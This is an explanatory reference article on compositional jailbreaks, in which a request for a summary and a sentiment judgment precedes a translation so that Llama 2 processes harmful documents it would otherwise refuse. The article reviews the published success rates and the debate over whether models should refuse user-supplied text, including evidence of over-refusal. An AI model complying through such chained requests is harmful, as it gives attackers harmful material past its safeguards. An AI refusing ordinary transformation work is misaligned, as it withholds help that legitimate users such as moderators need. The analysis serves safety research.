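# Compositional attacks on language models that combine weakly aligned tasks

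## What does it mean to combine weakly aligned tasks?

A compositional attack on a language model combines two or more tasks, or two or more ways of rewriting a request, so that the model processes harmful input it would otherwise refuse. Each part often looks harmless on its own. For example, a model may refuse to translate a dangerous text but agree to summarize it, so an attacker can ask for a summary first and then a translation. Summarization is weakly aligned in this case because the model refuses harmful input less often when summarizing than when doing other tasks. Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, used the term after comparing how often models refused the same harmful documents under different instructions. Whether a task is weakly aligned also depends on the model, since models may differ in which tasks make them less likely to refuse.

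If one weakly aligned task loosens a model's refusals, several might loosen them further. Whether they do depends on what "combining" means, what researchers count as a success, and how much extra effect counts as "compounding".

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. At that point it can continue text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers then train it further on examples that pair an instruction with a good response, which is called instruction tuning. Many of these examples are everyday language tasks. FLAN, a well-known collection, consists of older research datasets for tasks such as summarizing and translating, rewritten as instructions.

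Safety training usually follows. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns from these preferences to score answers, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score well. If people preferred answers that politely declined to explain how to make a weapon over answers that explained it, the model learns to refuse such requests. Because it learns this from examples, its behavior on unfamiliar kinds of prompts depends partly on what the examples covered. The safety datasets that Fu and colleagues reviewed in 2023 all consisted of chats or questions and answers, a much narrower range than the tasks in instruction tuning.

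*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a technique for getting a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in role-play, some encode it in a cipher, and some append a string of characters found by automated search. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report, describes developers who train a model to refuse and then also filter its inputs and outputs after release. An answer may therefore be blocked even if the model doesn't refuse.

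### Who supplies the harmful content

Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that a developer has forbidden its model to help anyone bake a lemon cake. A user can test the ban by asking how to bake one. The user can also paste in a complete lemon cake recipe and ask the model to summarize it, translate it into Chinese, or classify it as "business" or "sport".

To answer the plain question, the model has to supply forbidden information from its own knowledge, whereas in the document task the user already has the information and the instruction is acceptable on its own. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) build on this distinction in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They call a task harmful if its intent violates a usage policy regardless of the accompanying text, and harmless if the problem lies only in the material the user has attached.

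People disagree about what a model should do with the pasted recipe. Chu and colleagues argue that it should stop. They cite the ethics code of an international association of translators, which requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, even though translating is a neutral act. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says they should translate, paraphrase, summarize, classify or reformat most text that a user provides, including text they would have to refuse to write from scratch. OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the content gains little from having it transformed, that simpler tools can do many of the same jobs, and that content moderators need this kind of help.

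The exception lets the model draw only on the user's own text, so it may not fill in missing steps, correct instructions meant for illicit use, or fetch forbidden material from a link. Sexual content involving minors is forbidden under any instruction. OpenAI's rule and the position of Chu and colleagues therefore agree on some tasks. One of the nine tasks that Chu and colleagues tested asks a model to complete and extend the attached text, which can lead it to add its own knowledge, and both would forbid that for a dangerous text.

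OpenAI's argument seems better when the model only translates a text, though it is weaker if the user cannot read the original and so gains a lot from the translation. A model that summarizes most of the harmful documents it receives has not necessarily malfunctioned, since its developer may have wanted it to do so. The case for calling the behavior a failure is much stronger when the model adds something the user did not have, or when an earlier task leads it to comply with a later request that it should have refused and otherwise would have.

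### Ways of combining tasks

The lemon cake ban can also serve to tell apart the main kinds of composition, which researchers have mostly studied separately.

**Several tasks in turn on one document.** The user pastes in the recipe and asks for a summary. With the recipe and the summary still in the context, the user then asks for a translation that the model would have refused if asked for it first. A longer version asks for two weakly aligned tasks before the translation, such as a summary and a judgment of the text's tone. The first message contains the full forbidden text, and later messages only add new instructions.

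**One harmful request in a bundle with harmless ones.** A single prompt asks how to bake a lemon cake, what two times five is, and what the capital of Peru is. If the cake question stands in for the harmful request, then in the terms of Tian and Tandon's *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) it is the target task, the other two are auxiliary tasks, and the whole prompt is a bundle. In their experiments, a separate language model rewrites the tasks as one flowing request, which can change the target's wording. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Batches?*, instead list the questions one after another. That format comes from batch prompting, which saves money by sending a model many questions in one call, so that it reads the shared instructions only once.

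When a prompt bundles several questions, a model can also refuse only part of it. Kim and colleagues observed models declining the entire prompt, declining the cake question and answering the rest, or answering everything. They treat the partial refusal as ideal, since declining the entire prompt is safe but withholds two harmless answers.

An attacker can **apply several rewriting techniques in turn to one request**. The only task here is the cake question, which the attacker might paraphrase and then translate into another language. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) study chains in which each technique works on the output of the one before. Order can therefore matter, and a later rewrite can erase an earlier one, so they check whether traces of both techniques survive in the final prompt. If one has vanished, the prompt reflects a single technique rather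 than a combination.

*AI Security Leaderboard* calls a single technique a "primitive" and a combination a "composite". Some primitives carry the harmful request and could work as an attack alone, while others only transform the text. Stacking techniques is also common outside the laboratory. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) range from single mechanisms to stacks of several strategies, and most came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards.

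A related family of attacks spreads the request over many turns of a conversation. The user might begin with the history of baking, move on to citrus desserts, and ask for the recipe only at the end. Bugnot and colleagues cite Crescendo, a published attack that escalates gradually like this. As in a series of tasks on one document, earlier exchanges prepare for later ones. But in a gradual conversation the user withholds the forbidden content for as long as possible, whereas the document attack shows it to the model at once.

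These kinds share a name and perhaps some causes, but a result for one may not hold for another. For instance, finding that two rewriting techniques interfere with each other does little to predict whether a summary makes a later translation more likely.

### Three measures of success

The process rate is the share of harmful documents on which a model performs the task instead of refusing. Fu and colleagues measured it with a list of stock refusal phrases, counting any response that contained one as a refusal and every other response as processing. This method is easy to apply but can err in both directions. A model may decline in words that are not on the list, which counts as processing. It may also, as Chu and colleagues note, open with an apology, continue with "however", and then give the harmful content, which can be counted as a refusal. Even an accurate process rate is a poor measure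 of harm, because a model that labels the tone of a dangerous text as "negative" has processed it without revealing anything.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge, now usually another model, finds that the target model gave the harmful answer. Judging criteria differ between papers, so the same percentage can represent quite different results. Kim and colleagues take a majority vote among three guard models, which are classifiers built to detect unsafe text. Bugnot and colleagues count an answer only if it is both unsafe and faithful to the original request, which excludes offensive but irrelevant responses.

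The number of attempts matters at least as much. Tian and Tandon count a request as a success if any one of up to 101 tries works. These tries are one direct request and 20 bundles at each size from two tasks to six. This is a reasonable model of a patient attacker, but it makes rare successes look common. If each try had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one of 20 tries would succeed 64% of the time, and at least one of 101 tries would succeed more than 99% of the time.

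Target preservation measures how fully a response carries out the target task. Tian and Tandon have a model grade each response on a five-level scale, which they convert to a score between 0 and 1. A refusal or a response that completes only the auxiliary tasks scores 0, and a response that fully carries out the target task scores 1.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose we ask a model to translate 100 forbidden recipes in full, with one attempt at each.

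| Response | Number | Counts as processed? | Preservation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a stock phrase | 10 | No | 0 |
| General remarks about baking | 70 | Yes | 0 |
| One or two translated fragments | 15 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Full translation | 5 | Yes | 1 |

The process rate is 90%, but mean target preservation is only about 0.09, so the high process rate alone doesn't show that the model's safeguards collapsed. The attack success rate is 5% if the judge accepts only full translations and 20% if it also accepts fragments.

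Success rate and preservation can diverge in a similar way in real results. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, Tian and Tandon report a success rate of 96% within 101 attempts but a mean preservation of 0.076 for bundles of six tasks. They warn against reading too much into the contrast, since the success rate depends on the best of many attempts, while the preservation score averages over all of them, including failures. The successful answers may therefore have been quite complete.

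### What "compounding" could mean

The weakest claim is that adding tasks raises the attack's success rate. For example, a model might process 10% of harmful documents with no preparation, 60% after one weakly aligned task, and 65% after two. Testing this claim requires holding the number of attempts fixed. Tian and Tandon's success rate is cumulative, so the result for bundles of six includes every success at smaller sizes and adds 20 new attempts. The rate therefore cannot fall as bundles grow, and a rise may come from the additional tasks, the additional attempts, or both.

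A stronger claim is that each task adds as much as the last, so the rate rises from 10% to 25%, then to 40% and 55%. People tend to picture this when they hear that risk "accumulates". The pattern can't continue indefinitely because no rate can exceed 100%. This limit also makes small later gains hard to interpret. If one task has already raised the rate to 90%, the next can add at most 10 percentage points, however much it weakens refusal.

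The strongest claim is that two tasks together raise the rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that, from the same starting rate of 10%, summarizing first raises the rate to 25% and judging the tone first raises it to 20%. Adding the separate effects of 15 and 10 points to the starting rate gives 35%. If the two tasks together produce 50%, they reinforce each other in this strict sense. If they produce 30%, the pair still beats either task alone but falls short of the sum. Testing the claim requires measuring the rate with neither task, with each one alone, and with both, so a curve that shows only how the rate changes with the number of tasks is not enough.

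Bugnot and colleagues call a pair of rewriting techniques synergistic when the pair succeeds more often than the better technique does alone. The 30% in the example would count as synergy by that standard, even though the second task added only half of what it achieves alone.

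## Do models refuse harmful documents less under some tasks than others?

An attacker can exploit weakly aligned tasks only if whether a model will process a harmful document depends on the instruction that comes with it. Fu and colleagues first argued for this dependence in December 2023 and presented the work in August 2024 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference. Earlier work had mostly tested refusal with questions, such as how to make a bomb.

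### Llama 2 and 6,985 harmful documents

Fu and colleagues needed long texts that a safety-trained model would not normally write, so they jailbroke models to get them. They started from about 500 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and attacked two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, with character strings found by automated search. They also reused intermediate strings from the search, which brought the total to 8,386 answers. Removing non-English texts left 7,573, and then removing repetitive ones left 6,985.

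That is about 14 documents per request, so many of them have similar content. The researchers therefore also tested four smaller sets of 1,000 texts each. For one, they sorted the documents into 1,000 clusters by similarity and took one from each. Two others contain the 1,000 documents that an automatic toxicity detector scored highest and the 1,000 it scored lowest. The last set contains the longest unsafe answers in BeaverTails, a separate collection of a model's answers that people had labeled as safe or unsafe.

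Two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, then received each document under eight conditions. Seven were everyday language tasks with wording from FLAN: summarizing the text, translating it into Chinese, answering a question about it, judging its sentiment, naming its topic, predicting its next sentence, and restoring its capital letters. In the eighth, the models received the document with no instruction. The table gives the process rates in percent.

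| Task | 7B, all documents | 13B, all documents | 7B, most toxic 1,000 | 7B, least toxic 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 26.0 | 28.5 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
| Sentiment | 18.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 | 31.4 |
| Capital letters | 16.1 | 22.0 | 7.1 | 30.6 |
| Question about the text | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 23.6 |
| Topic | 12.7 | 16.6 | 7.1 | 25.4 |
| No instruction | 11.6 | 11.2 | 7.2 | 24.1 |
| Next sentence | 8.7 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 21.2 |
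| Translation | 7.7 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 19.0 |

Llama 2 usually refused summarization least and translation most. Across the ten combinations of model size and document set, summarization had the highest process rate in nine and translation had the lowest in nine. The smaller model behaved much the same when the researchers averaged over five differently worded prompts for each task.

The 7B model summarized more than three times as many documents as it translated. But it still refused to summarize about three-quarters of them, so summarization is "weakly aligned" only relative to the other tasks. Compared with giving the model a document without an instruction, asking for a summary more than doubled the process rate, from 11.6% to 26.0%, while asking for a translation lowered it to 7.7%.

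Llama 2's refusal rates did not match how harmful the outputs would be. Fu and colleagues scored the outputs for harm with a classifier. Summaries, translations and texts with restored capitals, all of which keep much of the original, scored highest, while sentiment judgments scored low. If refusals had depended on the harm in the output, Llama 2 should have refused the three high-scoring tasks most often, but it did so only for translation.

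Vicuna, ChatGLM2 and Falcon, all small open models, performed the tasks on nearly every harmful document, so the researchers left them out because they had almost no refusals to study. Google's Gemini Pro showed hardly any difference between tasks when the researchers started a new chat for each of 100 documents. It summarized 42 and translated 39, a difference well within chance for a sample this small. When they ran all the documents through one long chat, where each earlier answer stayed in view, it summarized 28 and translated 4. That gap is wider than Llama 2's, but it probably arose mainly because one refused translation made the next refusal more likely, so the new-chat results are the better measure of a single task's effect.

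The evidence for a task gap in this paper therefore comes mainly from Llama 2. A separate experiment in the paper exploits the gap by asking for a summary before a translation.

### Nine tasks and nine models

In March 2026 Chu and colleagues published a broader comparison. They generated harmful texts by asking a model without safeguards 50 questions in each of ten categories and collecting five answers to each question. The final dataset has 1,357 texts. The categories follow OpenAI's moderation policy and cover hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. There is no separate category for bomb-making or tax fraud, which AdvBench includes. To check whether machine-written texts could substitute for real ones, they compared how models responded to 184 posts from the forum 4chan and to machine-rewritten versions of those posts, and found no significant difference.

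The nine tasks differ in how much they depend on the attached text. Translating it into Chinese, polishing it and summarizing it need little beyond the text itself. Extending it, explaining it and turning it into a story let the model draw on its own knowledge. Two other tasks ask for posts about an invented ethnic group that follow either the style or the topic of the text. The last task asks for concrete suggestions on how to spread the text's content to the public. Chu and colleagues call all nine tasks harmless, though that description is hard to justify for the last one.

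Each model received every text once under every task, giving 12,213 responses per model. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which had an agreement score of 0.81 with human annotators, labeled each response harmful or harmless. The harmful-response rate excludes bland, harmless answers, which a process rate would include. Another model rated how closely the harmful responses followed the attached text, from 1 (not based on it) to 5 (fully based on it). The table shows averages over the nine models.

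| Task | Harmful responses (%) | Reliance on the attached text (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 51.2 | 4.9 |
| Summarization | 40.0 | 5.0 |
| Explanation | 35.2 | 4.9 |
| Story writing | 32.5 | 4.8 |
| Polishing | 31.9 | 4.9 |
| Extension | 26.8 | 4.8 |
| Advice on spreading the content | 14.5 | 4.6 |
| Posts in the same style | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Posts on the same topic | 7.1 | 3.2 |

The task still matters a great deal, but translation now leads to harmful output most often instead of least often. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, gave harmful output for 95.6% of the texts when translating and 74.0% when summarizing.

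The choice of model mattered even more than the choice of task. Out of nine tasks, an average text drew harmful responses in 4.035 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.942 from Qwen3, 3.498 from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.195 from GPT-5.2. Llama 3 averaged only 0.178, or about one harmful response for every six texts with all nine tasks taken together. (Its average rate by task, 4.3%, would imply about twice as many, so the two published figures do not quite fit. It is the most resistant model on either.)

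The kind of harm also made a difference. A text with graphic violence drew harmful responses in an average of 4.813 tasks, compared with 0.883 for a hateful text. Even Llama 3 reached 1.559 tasks for graphic violence.

GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 1.905. Chu and colleagues conclude that safety in this respect does not steadily improve as models are updated. That conclusion fits the numbers, but the worse score may reflect a deliberate choice, since a model that followed OpenAI's permissive rule on user-supplied text more closely would score worse on this test.

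In a smaller experiment on where the harmful content comes from, Chu and colleagues gave models 94 hateful texts and asked them to write posts about a fictional character, using either the attached text alone or the text and the model's own knowledge. Human annotators judged the responses. Restricting GPT-4 Turbo to the attached text raised its harmful-response rate by 32 percentage points. The rise was 23 points for Vicuna, 13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 for Google's small Gemma model, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced nothing harmful either way.

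Chu and colleagues infer that models scrutinize their own knowledge more strictly than material from the user. A more mundane explanation is that a model restricted to a hateful text as its only source will probably put more of that text into its post. Chu and colleagues also found that explicitly telling models to check the text first sharply reduced harmful translations, so the models could often recognize the problem when prompted to look for it.

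### Why translation moved from last to first

The two studies used different documents, counted different things and tested different models. Any of these could have changed translation's place in the ranking.

The documents seem the least likely cause. Fu and colleagues tried five sets that varied widely in toxicity and origin, and in every set both sizes of Llama 2 summarized more documents than they translated. More toxic texts lowered both rates, especially for translation. The 7B model translated 19.0% of the least toxic set and 2.3% of the most toxic. If other models respond to toxicity as Llama 2 does, Chu and colleagues' hateful and violent texts should have pushed translation further down the list.

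Text length is no better an explanation. The 2026 texts were fairly short, averaging roughly 230 to 390 tokens (words or pieces of words) depending on the category, which might matter because Llama 2 processed long BeaverTails texts more often than short ones under most tasks. But Chu and colleagues found that lengthening a text by repeating it made little difference to translation in most models. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were the exceptions, and only when the input approached the longest they could handle.

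Counting harmful outputs instead of refusals has a bigger effect. Suppose again that lemon cake recipes are forbidden. A summary might only mention that the text explains how to bake a lemon cake, which a judge could let pass, whereas a faithful translation contains the whole recipe. Results for Vicuna suggest how far the two measures can diverge. It performed nearly every task in a 2023 test that measured refusals, but in a 2026 test that counted harmful outputs, a slightly later version produced them in only 43.2% of responses.

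Still, the change of measure could hardly have reversed Llama 2's ranking. The 7B model translated 7.7% of the full document set and summarized 26.0%. Even if every translation was harmful, translation would have produced more harmful outputs only if fewer than three in ten summaries were harmful. That is unlikely, given that the classifier scored summaries among the most harmful outputs. If anything, errors in counting refusals probably made the measured gap smaller than the true one. Gemini Pro sometimes refused to translate with an apology in Chinese, and if Llama 2 did the same, a list of English refusal phrases would have counted the apology as a translation.

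The remaining difference, the choice of models, probably explains most of the reversal. Both studies tested Llama 2 7B, but in the 2026 study it gave harmful output in only 8.7% of responses on average. The overall average, which also included Qwen3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, therefore mostly reflects the more compliant models. Llama 2's particular reluctance to translate may also never have been common, since it did not appear in Gemini Pro in separate chats or in the small models that processed nearly everything.

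When a model rarely refuses either task, the remaining difference seems to come from how harm is measured. A count of harmful outputs will tend to be higher for translation, because a translation keeps every sentence and a summary does not. Qwen3's rates of 95.6% for translation and 74.0% for summarization fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the summaries not counted as harmful could be refusals or harmless summaries. Giving Llama 2 and Qwen3 the same documents and recording both refusals and harmful outputs could settle the question. Until then, it is safest to assume that a ranking of tasks applies only to the model it was measured on.

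### Should a model refuse this work at all?

Both research groups count it as a failure when a model processes a harmful document. Chu and colleagues, who hold models to the standards of human translators, give the example of an English text on ways to bully people. Translating it into French adds no new methods, but it lets French speakers who couldn't read the original learn them. They also cite the case of Tarek Mehanna, a Massachusetts man convicted on terrorism-related charges in 2011, which raised the question of whether translating jihadist texts can be a crime.

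Practical needs support OpenAI's contrary view that a user who already has the text should usually get help with it. A moderator who receives a threatening post in Thai needs to know what it says. Researchers who translate safety tests into other languages need accurate translations of harmful prompts, but they run into refusals from the models that would otherwise translate best. Refusing such users protects nobody, since they already have the text. In an extreme case, Llama 2 7B declined to name the topic of about seven in eight harmful documents, although the answer would have been a single label.

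Experiments can partly show how much legitimate use a stricter model would lose. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Task Defense*, trained Llama 1 and Llama 2 on harmful documents paired with refusals, mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions. They then asked the models to summarize harmless texts. After training on 2,000 refusal examples, Llama 1 summarized only 28 of 100 ordinary news articles and 62 of 100 harmless texts from BeaverTails. Llama 2 summarized 98 and 96, respectively.

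The loss of usefulness can therefore be severe or close to nothing, depending on the model. But news articles are an easy test. The harder cases are texts that really are harmful but are submitted for a legitimate purpose, such as a historian's propaganda leaflet or the moderator's threatening post. A model that judges only the text will refuse both, and counting the harmless documents it still accepts will not reveal this loss. Chu and colleagues say that over-refusal does not occur in their study because all of their texts are severe violations, though they accept that a model could wrongly refuse to explain what a discriminatory term means. Their study could not have detected over-refusal of harmful texts anyway, because it includes no users whose reasons for asking would matter.

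Refusal is easier to justify when the model adds something of its own, and how much it adds depends on the task. In Chu and colleagues' study, harmful translations, summaries and polished texts scored close to 5 for reliance on the user's material, which supports OpenAI's claim that the model contributes little of its own. When asked to write posts in a text's style, Gemini 3 Pro produced harmful posts for 41.4% of the texts, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.2. These posts scored only 1.8 for reliance on the source, so they gave the user new harmful material, which neither OpenAI nor Chu and colleagues would defend. The 14.5% average for advice on spreading harmful content is also hard to excuse, because the user is asking for help with the harm itself.

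Translation remains the difficult case, because the model usually can't tell a moderator from a propagandist. A short summary and a label for the type of content would be enough for many moderators and would pass on less of the text, though someone handling an appeal or a court case may need the exact words. This would give developers a reason to make translation somewhat stricter than summarization, as it was in Llama 2, at least for texts that would do harm by reaching a new audience. There is no comparable reason to refuse to name a text's topic.

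## Does a second weakly aligned task add to the effect of the first?

Making translation stricter than summarization helps little if a user can get the translation by asking for a summary first. Fu and colleagues tested this on Llama 2, mainly the 7B version. They then added a second weakly aligned task between the summary and the translation.

### One task before the target

In these tests, the first exchange stays in the context when the model receives the target task. In Fu and colleagues' printed example, the second message also includes the harmful document again.

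Asking for a summary beforehand raised the translation rate across all 6,985 documents from 7.7% to 29.2%. The rate for naming the topic rose from 12.7% to 26.7%, and the rate for judging the sentiment rose from 18.9% to 75.2%. The rates for some tasks barely changed. For example, the model summarized 26.0% of the documents when first asked and 28.1% when it had already been asked for a summary.

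The paper reports an 813% increase in translation on the 1,000 most toxic documents, from 2.3% to 21.0%. The model translated 210 documents instead of 23 and still refused the other 790. The percentage increase is so large mainly because the starting rate was so low, so percentage points are a better guide here. Sentiment judgments on the same documents rose from 10.5% to 67.8%, which is a smaller percentage increase (546%) but about three times as many percentage points.

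The results for the larger 13B model were mostly in the same direction as those for the smaller model, but the effect on translation was much weaker. Summarizing first raised the translation rate on the full set from 10.5% to 15.7%, a gain of 5 points compared with 22 for the smaller model. Fu and colleagues still call the two models' results essentially identical.

### Is a summary special?

Fu and colleagues tested every combination of their eight conditions, with one as the first request and one as the target. They used the 1,000 long unsafe answers from BeaverTails and the 7B model. The table gives the process rates, in percent, for five of the targets.

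| First request | Translation | Question about the text | Topic | Capital letters | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 30.4 | 22.7 | 30.1 | 34.9 |
| Summarization | 32.8 | 33.3 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 71.6 |
| Sentiment | 32.6 | 33.8 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 44.7 |
| Question about the text | 29.1 | 24.6 | 35.4 | 34.8 | 72.3 |
| No instruction | 26.1 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 73.0 |
| Topic | 27.6 | 31.6 | 20.4 | 34.3 | 71.5 |
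| Capital letters | 25.4 | 32.3 | 34.5 | 26.5 | 73.0 |
| Next sentence | 18.0 | 24.0 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 76.5 |
| Translation | 8.6 | 18.4 | 21.3 | 19.1 | 66.3 |

Summarization and sentiment weakened refusal most, if we rank the first requests separately for each target and average the ranks. They are also the two tasks the model performed most readily on these documents when asked directly. Translation comes last in both rankings, and the tasks in between fall in nearly the same order. This match is the paper's best evidence that a task's own weak alignment makes it useful for attacking other tasks.

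The bottom row is a control for whether any earlier request makes the model refuse less often. Asking for a translation first lowered the process rate for six of the eight targets. The model answered questions about 18.4% of the documents instead of 30.4%, and it responded to documents with no instruction 13.8% of the time instead of 32.1%. Asking for the same task twice didn't reliably help either. In five of the eight cases, the second request succeeded less often than a single request.

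People can react in the opposite way after refusing a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 1975 field experiment in which people heard a small request after turning down a larger one. Half of them agreed to the small request, compared with 16.7% of people who heard only the small request. Naming a document's topic is a much smaller request than translating it, but Llama 2 named the topic no more often after a translation request (21.3%) than before one (22.7%).

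However, Llama 2 refused more than nine in ten of the translation requests but only about two-thirds of the summary requests, so the control conversations more often contained a refusal before the target task. The comparison therefore shows that an earlier request alone is not enough, but it doesn't separate the effect of the kind of task from the effect of the model agreeing to do it.

The totals suggest that whether the model agrees to the first task matters a lot. On the BeaverTails documents, the model agreed to summarize 34.4% when asked directly. After a summary request, it translated 32.8%, answered questions about 33.3%, restored capitals in 36.0% and named the topic of 36.6%. Without the summary request, these four rates ranged from 7.7% to 30.4%, but with it they all ended up close to the summary rate. The full set showed the same pattern, with a summary rate of 26.0% and rates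 for the four target tasks between 26.1% and 29.2%. A simple explanation is that the model mostly performed the target task for the documents it had just agreed to summarize and refused the rest. Matching totals don't prove this, because the two tasks could have succeeded on different documents. Splitting the results by whether the model agreed to summarize each document would show whether they did.

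Sentiment analysis is an exception to the pattern. Its process rate rose to at least 66% whichever other task came first, even translation, so the choice of first task made little difference. Part of the increase may come from how the researchers counted refusals. A model that has just declined to translate a text can call it "negative" or "harmful" without using a stock refusal phrase, and that response would count as processing.

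### Adding a second task

Fu and colleagues built their compositional attack from the two strongest first tasks, asking for a summary, then a judgment of sentiment, and then the target task. The table compares this attack with the target task alone and with a summary followed by the target task, on four sets of 1,000 documents. The averages over all eight targets were calculated for this reference.

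| Documents | Target | No preparation (%) | Summary first (%) | Summary, then sentiment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic | Translation | 2.3 | 21.0 | 36.7 |
| | Average of eight | 8.3 | 22.4 | 33.6 |
| Least toxic | Translation | 19.0 | 40.9 | 58.2 |
| | Average of eight | 26.8 | 41.9 | 54.6 |
| Diverse topics | Translation | 10.1 | 41.1 | 61.0 |
| | Average of eight | 17.6 | 36.2 | 52.9 |
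| BeaverTails | Translation | 7.7 | 32.8 | 50.7 |
| | Average of eight | 26.4 | 37.8 | 49.1 |

(The December 2023 version of the paper swaps the labels of the diverse and BeaverTails sets in its table of two-step results. The rates without preparation, which match the rest of the paper, show which set is which.)

Adding a second task usually raised the process rate above that for a summary alone. It did so in 14 of 16 cases on the diverse and BeaverTails sets, and in 28 of 32 cases when the most and least toxic documents were included.

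On average, the second task added nearly as much as the first. The average rate on the BeaverTails documents rose by 11.3 points with the summary and by another 11.3 with the sentiment judgment. The two gains were also almost equal for some individual targets. On the diverse set, the rate for restoring capitals rose from 24.3% to 39.1% to 53.8%, and the rate for naming the topic rose from 17.0% to 37.0% to 56.7%. But translation gained less from the second task than from the first on all four sets.

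Sentiment is the target in three of the four exceptions. Its rate fell from 71.6% to 67.4% on the BeaverTails documents, and it also fell on both toxicity sets. In these conversations the model had already judged the sentiment once and was asked to judge it again. In the table of first requests, sentiment also gained much less from following itself than from following any other task.

The remaining exception is answering questions about the BeaverTails documents, where the rate stayed at 33.3%. On the other three sets, the second task raised this rate by 18 to 22 points. The unchanged BeaverTails figure could be a coincidence or a copying error, so it is weak evidence that the second task sometimes has no effect.

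### Do the two effects add up?

Whether the two tasks reinforce each other is a separate matter. Fu and colleagues report the four rates needed to test it (neither task, each one alone, and both) only for the BeaverTails documents, and they did not run the test themselves. If the separate gains simply add, then

predicted rate = rate after summary + rate after sentiment − rate with neither.

For translation, adding only a summary raised the starting rate of 7.7% by 25.1 points, and adding only a sentiment judgment raised it by 24.9. If these effects were additive, using both tasks would give a rate of 57.7%. The measured rate was 50.7%, which is 7.0 points lower. The last two columns below are again this reference's own calculations.

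| Target | Neither (%) | Summary first (%) | Sentiment first (%) | Both (%) | Predicted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 34.4 | 35.9 | 47.6 | 58.8 | 49.1 | +9.7 |
| Capital letters | 30.1 | 36.0 | 35.8 | 50.4 | 41.7 | +8.7 |
| Topic | 22.7 | 36.6 | 38.1 | 59.8 | 52.0 | +7.8 |
| No instruction | 32.1 | 30.9 | 30.4 | 36.8 | 29.2 | +7.6 |
| Next sentence | 19.2 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
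| Question about the text | 30.4 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 36.7 | −3.4 |
| Translation | 7.7 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 50.7 | 57.7 | −7.0 |
| Sentiment | 34.9 | 71.6 | 44.7 | 67.4 | 81.4 | −14.0 |

Small differences in this table could be chance. With 1,000 documents, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way, and a rate near 8% has a margin of just under 2. Each difference combines four such rates, which widens the margin to between 5 and 6 points. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because this calculation assumes separate samples and the four rates came from the same documents. The results for next sentence and for questions are compatible with simple addition. The combination did better than the sum on four targets and worse on two. Since there are eight comparisons in the table, the differences of 7 or 8 points are only suggestive.

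The large difference in the summarization row is uncertain because the paper gives two values for the same measurement. The rate for a summary after an earlier summary is 35.9% in two tables and 44.8% in the one that compares first requests. With 44.8%, the prediction rises to 58.0% and the difference shrinks to only 0.8 points. The 13B model's rate for the same case is also 44.8%, so that number may have been copied by mistake. However, 44.8% fits better with the rest of its table, where every first request except translation brought summarization to at least 46.5%.

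Bugnot and colleagues apply a looser standard to pairs of rewriting techniques: a pair only has to be more effective than the better of its two members alone. Six of the eight targets meet this standard, including translation, and the exceptions are questions and sentiment.

The shortfall for translation also depends on what "adding" means. Comparing percentage points doesn't account for the second task having fewer refusals left to remove. Llama 2 refused to translate 92.3% of these documents with no preparation and about 67% after either task alone, so each task left about 73% of the refusals in place. If both did so in turn, the refusal rate would be 92.3% × 0.73 × 0.73, or about 49%, and the process rate would be about 51%. Fu and colleagues measured 50.7%, so for translation the second task seems to have worked about as well as the first on the refusals that remained.

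The other results still differ from the same method's predictions. Topic reached 59.8%, above the predicted 49.2%, and capital letters reached 50.4%, above the predicted 41.2%. Sentiment reached 67.4%, below the predicted 75.9%. By either method, therefore, the two tasks reinforced each other for some targets.

One possible reason is that Llama 2 accepted the sentiment request more often after a summary request than on its own. Asked directly, it judged the sentiment of only 34.9% of the documents, so the "sentiment first" column mostly reflects conversations that began with a refusal. After a summary request, it judged the sentiment of 71.6%, so it had usually just agreed to a task when the target task arrived. If agreement carries over from one task to the next, the summary would help both directly and by making the model more likely to accept the sentiment task.

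Fu and colleagues could have checked this by reversing the order. Their control for earlier requests covers only a single first task, so they could also have tried two strict tasks before the target to measure how much of the extra gain comes from a longer conversation alone.

### Later models and longer chains

Fu and colleagues suggest that more steps could make the attack stronger, but they tested only two tasks before the target. Nearly equal gains from the first two tasks are weak evidence of what a fifth or a tenth would add. On the BeaverTails documents, the average rate across targets was already 49% after two tasks, so if each further task added another 11 points, the rate would reach 100% within five more. The gains would more likely shrink well before that, as they already did for translation.

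A limited search found no replication of the two-step attack on later models and no test of a longer chain of document tasks, though either may exist. The December 2023 version of the paper reports similar trends for GPT-4 on a small number of documents and shows an example in which the model refused a translation but provided it after a summary. It gives no rates for GPT-4, so the measured results all come from Llama 2 models, which were released in 2023.

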